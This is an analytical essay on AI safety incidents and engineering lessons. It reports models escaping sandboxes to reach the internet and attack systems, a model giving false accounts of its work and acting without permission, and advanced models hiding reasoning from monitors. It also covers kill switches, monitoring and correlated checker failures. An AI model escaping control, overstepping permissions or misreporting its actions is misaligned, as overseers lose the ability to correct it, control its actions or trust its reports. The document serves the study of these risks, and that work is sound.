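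Before the launch, OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July. In a simulation built from the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, on September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks significantly more often than Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Both results can be right, because training a model not to repeat a failure its developers have studied doesn't guarantee that it will behave well in a different situation.

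### The September pause

On September 20 another OpenAI research model reached the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the model was training on a search task, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried to get around the restriction and eventually reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI had already written a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence that the training was safe enough to go ahead. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did detect a successful attempt, and a person acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A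 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 without internet access. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though its reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

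During the pause, on September 28, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors in some ways but more deceptive, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside services when that could be unsafe.

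### What the pauses cost

| Work at OpenAI | Stopped or delayed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | July | Resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed August 18 | Resumed |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by August 18 | Restarted August 28 |
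| GPT-6 Astra | From August 7 | Released September 3 |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | September 20 | Resumed October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Release cancelled |

OpenAI says that the work after July brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a total. Experts told Fortune (2026) in August that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the delayed research and whatever Hugging Face spent on repairs. OpenAI's agents also accessed an Australian government health statistics site, and the company apologised for giving the Australian authorities too little information and for giving it too late.

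The extra monitoring is ongoing, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If the supply of chips is fixed, the company can do about 17% less of the monitored work ($1 - 1/1.2$). The monitoring that OpenAI released with Astra can also pause or stop customers' legitimate jobs, especially long ones.

These pauses were short compared with the 20-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. OpenAI could restart within weeks partly because it decided for itself when its own work was safe to resume.

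### OpenAI's new controls

On November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research runs without relying on a model or its surrounding software to obey an order. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After someone cancels a job, the software can take up to 35 seconds to stop generating output, because it stores recent permissions instead of requesting a new one each time. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company designed the system to keep working when other systems fail.

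The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, and staff then had up to another 30 minutes to show the alert was false. A stop could therefore take about an hour, with Control Room's 35 seconds making up only 1% of that time. The monitoring program can also order a stop itself, which is much faster but means false alarms will interrupt useful work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have led to a stop. Stopping a model can't undo what it has already done, such as copying private data to a public site.

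OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes the wider set of rules. Frontier training now takes place with no live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models constantly try to break out of the research systems to test the barriers. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

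During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Employees can later give the model access to the internet, workplace messages and company code, so safety then depends more on the model's own behaviour. Agents therefore start with little freedom and get more after review, as Utah's prescribing software does, but OpenAI has not published a pass mark like Utah's 95% agreement with doctors.

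Every research job that uses agents must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. September's failure shows that approval alone isn't enough, because a carefully written safety case can still rest on a false assumption. The constant attempts to break out are valuable because they test those assumptions.

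OpenAI's own staff do most of this checking. In November the company agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and speed before safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

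### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found similar problems when it searched its own records after the Hugging Face break-in. On July 23 it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests the same day, because Claude might have reached the internet. The incidents went back to April and involved three models, including one Anthropic had built only for research. As at OpenAI, the tests had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally applies to released models, although the models had been through their usual safety training.

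Anthropic then built a classifier to recognise when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking an attempt is better than stopping the model 35 seconds later, but the classifier may miss some attempts, so a company also needs a way to halt a run.

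Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, in cybersecurity and other areas. In tests run inside the company's sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. Models did exploit some misconfigured sandboxes, but they didn't compromise anything outside them. These results are reassuring about the sandbox software, but they don't cover tests run without it.

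### The models that stay inside

By late November, some staff doubted that better tests would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees questioned whether their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to get around restrictions for a higher score. They also said the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Hidden reasoning would weaken OpenAI's new controls in particular, because its monitoring depends partly on reading what a model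 writes as it works.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most employees think. But Anthropic's point about internal models is hard to dispute, since an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

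The unreleased models are capable. Daily Sabah reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Even a deceptive model can be useful for such work, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but there is no comparable way to check that an agent with access to a company's computers has done nothing beyond its task. One option under discussion is to offer the strongest models only through limited applications in business, science and mathematics.

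### Slowed by the rules, or not ready?

People who think safety holds back capability can quote OpenAI. The company wrote in its November post that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying of that decision that "there's a trade-off". The opposing view is that these systems were not yet usable, and the delay was the time needed to add what they lacked.

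The delay to GPT-6 Astra fits the first view best. OpenAI held the model back because of its capabilities, before it had harmed anyone, and part of the work was to stop criminals from misusing it. Preventing misuse protects the public but does little for honest customers, and the model may even refuse their legitimate security work.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the second view. A customer who gives an agent a long job needs it to stay within its permissions and report truthfully on what it did. A model that does neither is a worse product, even if it solves harder problems. The training pauses also followed actual failures, and work resumed once OpenAI had dealt with them. In a smaller case from July, OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, and better monitoring later allowed it to restore that access. When the company replayed sessions in which the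 model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions, and those they missed were minor.

OpenAI could test directly whether GPT-6.1 Astra was ready for release by giving it and its predecessor the same jobs, with the same supervision, in isolated copies of real workplaces. The test would count the work that customers would accept after learning everything the agent had done, then subtract the damage from overstepping and false reports. If GPT-6.1 still produced more value than its predecessor, customers lost something when OpenAI decided not to release it; if it produced less, it was not ready. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

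Looking at whether rivals moved ahead is of limited help, because Anthropic did not carry on entirely as normal. It stopped some of its testing in July and delayed a training run. Yet in August, days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February it had dropped a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, partly because rivals might not pause too.

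The effect of the pauses would also be hard to detect. Suppose OpenAI made no progress at all during its two pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, while a rival's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days. The rival would gain a factor of

$$2^{25/131} \approx 1.14,$$

or 14%. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 hours to 40, so a gap of 14% would disappear in the noise. Even a clear lead would show only that pausing is expensive, which people on both sides can accept. It would count against the second view only if the rival had released models with the same faults and customers had been able to rely on them anyway.

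## Do lessons from aviation and industry apply to AI agents?

The safety cases that OpenAI now requires come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In March 2021 Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at the company, wrote on Twitter that if AI developers adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He said he was one of the people who worry that AI could cause human extinction, but called their rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" such smart people had ever made. Achiam later led OpenAI's mission alignment team and had left the company by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

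### How much the two sides agree

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They compared test measurements with those predictions because a mismatch could reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

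Byrnes accepts much of Achiam's argument, calling these practices "the bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to be such a system. But he objects that nobody yet knows how to apply the practices to AGI. He also thinks Achiam should direct his criticism at OpenAI and its rivals, which he thinks have neither the culture nor the time for this kind of engineering. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* similarly calls ordinary safety practices necessary but not sufficient, though they might at least show developers that they need to stop.

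Whether engineers can apply the practices depends on the agent. Utah's acne-prescribing software is a narrow agent. Byrnes has in mind an "AGI Jeff Bezos", which would found and run an innovative company by itself. Today's coding agents fall somewhere in between.

### A written specification

Achiam wanted hundreds of pages of documentation that set out the required behaviour and acceptable error for each application. He thought developers would learn more from asking how to stop an AI that manages money from causing enormous losses than from asking how to detect one that seeks power. This approach suits the prescribing software, which has a list of eight medicines, a list of patients to refuse, and a pass mark. But Byrnes points out that nobody could have written such a document for Amazon in 1994, because the modern cloud computing business did not exist until the company invented it. An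 agent that founds companies would be valuable largely because it did things its owner could not have specified.

A specification could instead list what the agent must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable agent will find loopholes in any such list, however long, if it obeys only the letter. An agent that obeys the spirit of the list would need only one rule, "Don't do bad things."

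His reply is convincing for rules that the agent interprets, but less so for rules other software enforces. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". Restrictions can have gaps too, like the package service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, but engineers can look for those gaps without working out what the agent is trying to do.

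One reader of Byrnes's post suggests using Nancy Leveson's methods, which start with the outcomes to prevent and work back to the conditions that allow them. For an inbox agent, the outcome might be the permanent loss of a message the owner wanted. If the email service keeps every deleted message for 30 days, the agent can't cause that loss immediately. This safeguard doesn't require anyone to specify how the agent should sort email.

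### Understood parts and a known environment

The sensor package worked in the sun's corona even though nobody could test it there, because its engineers understood it well enough to predict how it would behave. Developers of AI agents mostly have test results without that understanding, and test results support conclusions only about conditions similar to those tested. Test results may be enough for a narrow agent if its owner keeps it within a restricted set of conditions, as mines do with driverless trucks.

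Another reader proposed starting with high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but only 10% reliable at high speed in cold rain. If 1% of its trips were in such conditions, its overall failure rate would be

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0091,$$

about 90 times its failure rate on the track. Nearly 99% of the failures would happen in the rain, and no amount of testing on the track would reveal them.

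Byrnes also does not think that gradual progress solves the problem. If people feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, he argues, testing one with a tenth of the yield first would not help. The analogy assumes that the danger appears suddenly. Some dangers have earlier warning signs, but people have to act on them. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

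Pan and colleagues propose a partial substitute, accelerated testing, in which engineers create harsh conditions so that faults appear sooner. For an agent, they might corrupt its memory, make its tools fail, or plant malicious instructions in the pages it reads. The tests then cover more conditions, but only those that someone has imagined.

Engineers can also rely on parts that are simple enough to understand. A reader of Byrnes's post suggests a switch that cuts power to a data centre. Engineers could analyse that switch thoroughly even if they could not predict what the AI would do. Someone would still have to recognise the danger and use the switch before the AI did irreversible harm or copied itself elsewhere.

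### Backups that fail together

Aviation regulators accept long flights over water partly because two engines rarely fail independently on the same flight. AI developers often try to get similar protection by having one model check another's work. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share $p$ of errors, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is

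$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides realistic values for the correlation. In the study, AI judges chose the better of two answers. The correlation between their mistakes averaged 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table applies those values to two checkers that each miss 1% of errors.

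| Correlation | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.21 | About 1 in 460 |
| 0.56 | About 1 in 180 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 1 in 100 |

Two copies of one model may answer differently because their answers are somewhat random, but they have the same training and therefore the same blind spots. If those blind spots account for all their misses, the second copy won't catch any errors that the first one misses.

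The middle rows are only illustrative, because the three leading judges were wrong about 8% of the time, not 1%, and rarer errors may be correlated differently. Hossain and colleagues also found that these judges erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If that ratio applied at 1%, both checkers would miss about one error in 1,300, far more than the one in 10,000 expected from independent checkers.

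Using a second model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading judge models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors.

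Programs written to the same specification also tend to fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller.

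Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average. Voting is good at removing the effect of such a program, but it did little about mistakes the programs shared. About a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each. In Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues' *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

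Safeguards built into a model by training can also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they are fully correlated, this happens in one case in ten. Based on theoretical analysis rather than experiments, they judge that three of the cheapest training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, share most of their weaknesses. For example, all three might fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned.

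A better backup uses different information or works in a different way. Pan and colleagues warn that an extra agent without new information only reprocesses the same evidence, and may lose details in the handover. For an agent that issues refunds, a program that compares each payment with the original order would probably be a better check than another copy of the agent.

### A design that stays fixed after testing

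A narrow agent's developer can freeze its model after testing, although the documents the agent reads and the tools it uses may still change. Byrnes expects AGI to keep learning as it works, so people would rely on a system different from the one they tested.

Pan and colleagues propose treating every lasting update to a self-modifying system as a repair. Engineers would record the new version, have it independently tested, and compare its failures with those of the old version. A person would approve any consequential change. These checks are necessary because an update can damage older abilities, or raise a score only by exploiting the evaluator.

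Frequent updates could make the process impractical. By the 3/n rule, an agent that does 500 tasks a week would need six weeks without a failure to show that it fails on no more than one task in 1,000. If it updated itself every week, no version would complete enough tasks to show this, so its owner would have to slow the updates, test many copies at once, or accept weaker evidence.

Comparing versions also requires a record of how much work each one did, which public reports of agent failures rarely include. Pan and colleagues had mileage records for self-driving test cars, so they could track the rate of disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. Cruise's later history is a reason for caution. Disengagements are frequent and mostly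 minor, and the decline in them gave little indication of how a Cruise car would respond to a woman trapped underneath it.

### Random errors and wrong aims

An inbox agent that misfiles one message in 20 at random has a different problem from one that hides every unpaid bill because its training rewarded short to-do lists. Statisticians separate these kinds of error with the formula

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

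Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. An agent shows bias if it consistently pursues the wrong aim, but also if it consistently lacks skill.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this formula to study how models fail. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question and calculated the share of the error that came from variance, which they call error-incoherence. That share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but sometimes more incoherent on the hardest ones.

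Longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found more incoherence in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation is less convincing for the coding tasks, which showed the same pattern, but some coding attempts may have become long because they had already gone wrong.

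The name of the measure is also misleading. Suppose a model passes a test with probability $s$, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared error is $1-s$ and its variance is $s(1-s)$, so its error-incoherence is

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{1-s} = s.$$

A model that passes 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9 for incoherence, while one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1, even though their results vary equally. RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that by this definition, a very capable model with tiny, inconsistent errors would be highly incoherent, while a rock would be coherent. The researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

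Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But their tasks had clear targets, and they acknowledge that badly specified training goals could become the main source of error as models improve. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, looks more like the result of a wrong aim than of random error.

### When greater reliability makes things worse

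Repeating a task and combining the answers reduces random error. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. A majority vote can make the result worse if the model is usually wrong. On a question with two options, a vote among 25 independent answers lowers a 40% error rate to about 15% but raises a 60% error rate to about 85%.

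Voting is also of little use once an agent has acted, because an action such as deleting a contract can't be repeated 25 times to average the results. More reliable steps help an agent complete long tasks, whatever its aim. They help it reconcile a company's accounts, which benefits the owner, but they also make it more likely to succeed if it is concealing a loss to get a better score.

A consistent fault is at least reproducible. If an agent deletes tax records on every run, a single test with a tax record in the inbox will expose it. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is much harder to catch. It could have an excellent reliability score and still pursue the wrong aim once deployed, so its owner would need restrictions and a stop mechanism that don't depend on its cooperation.
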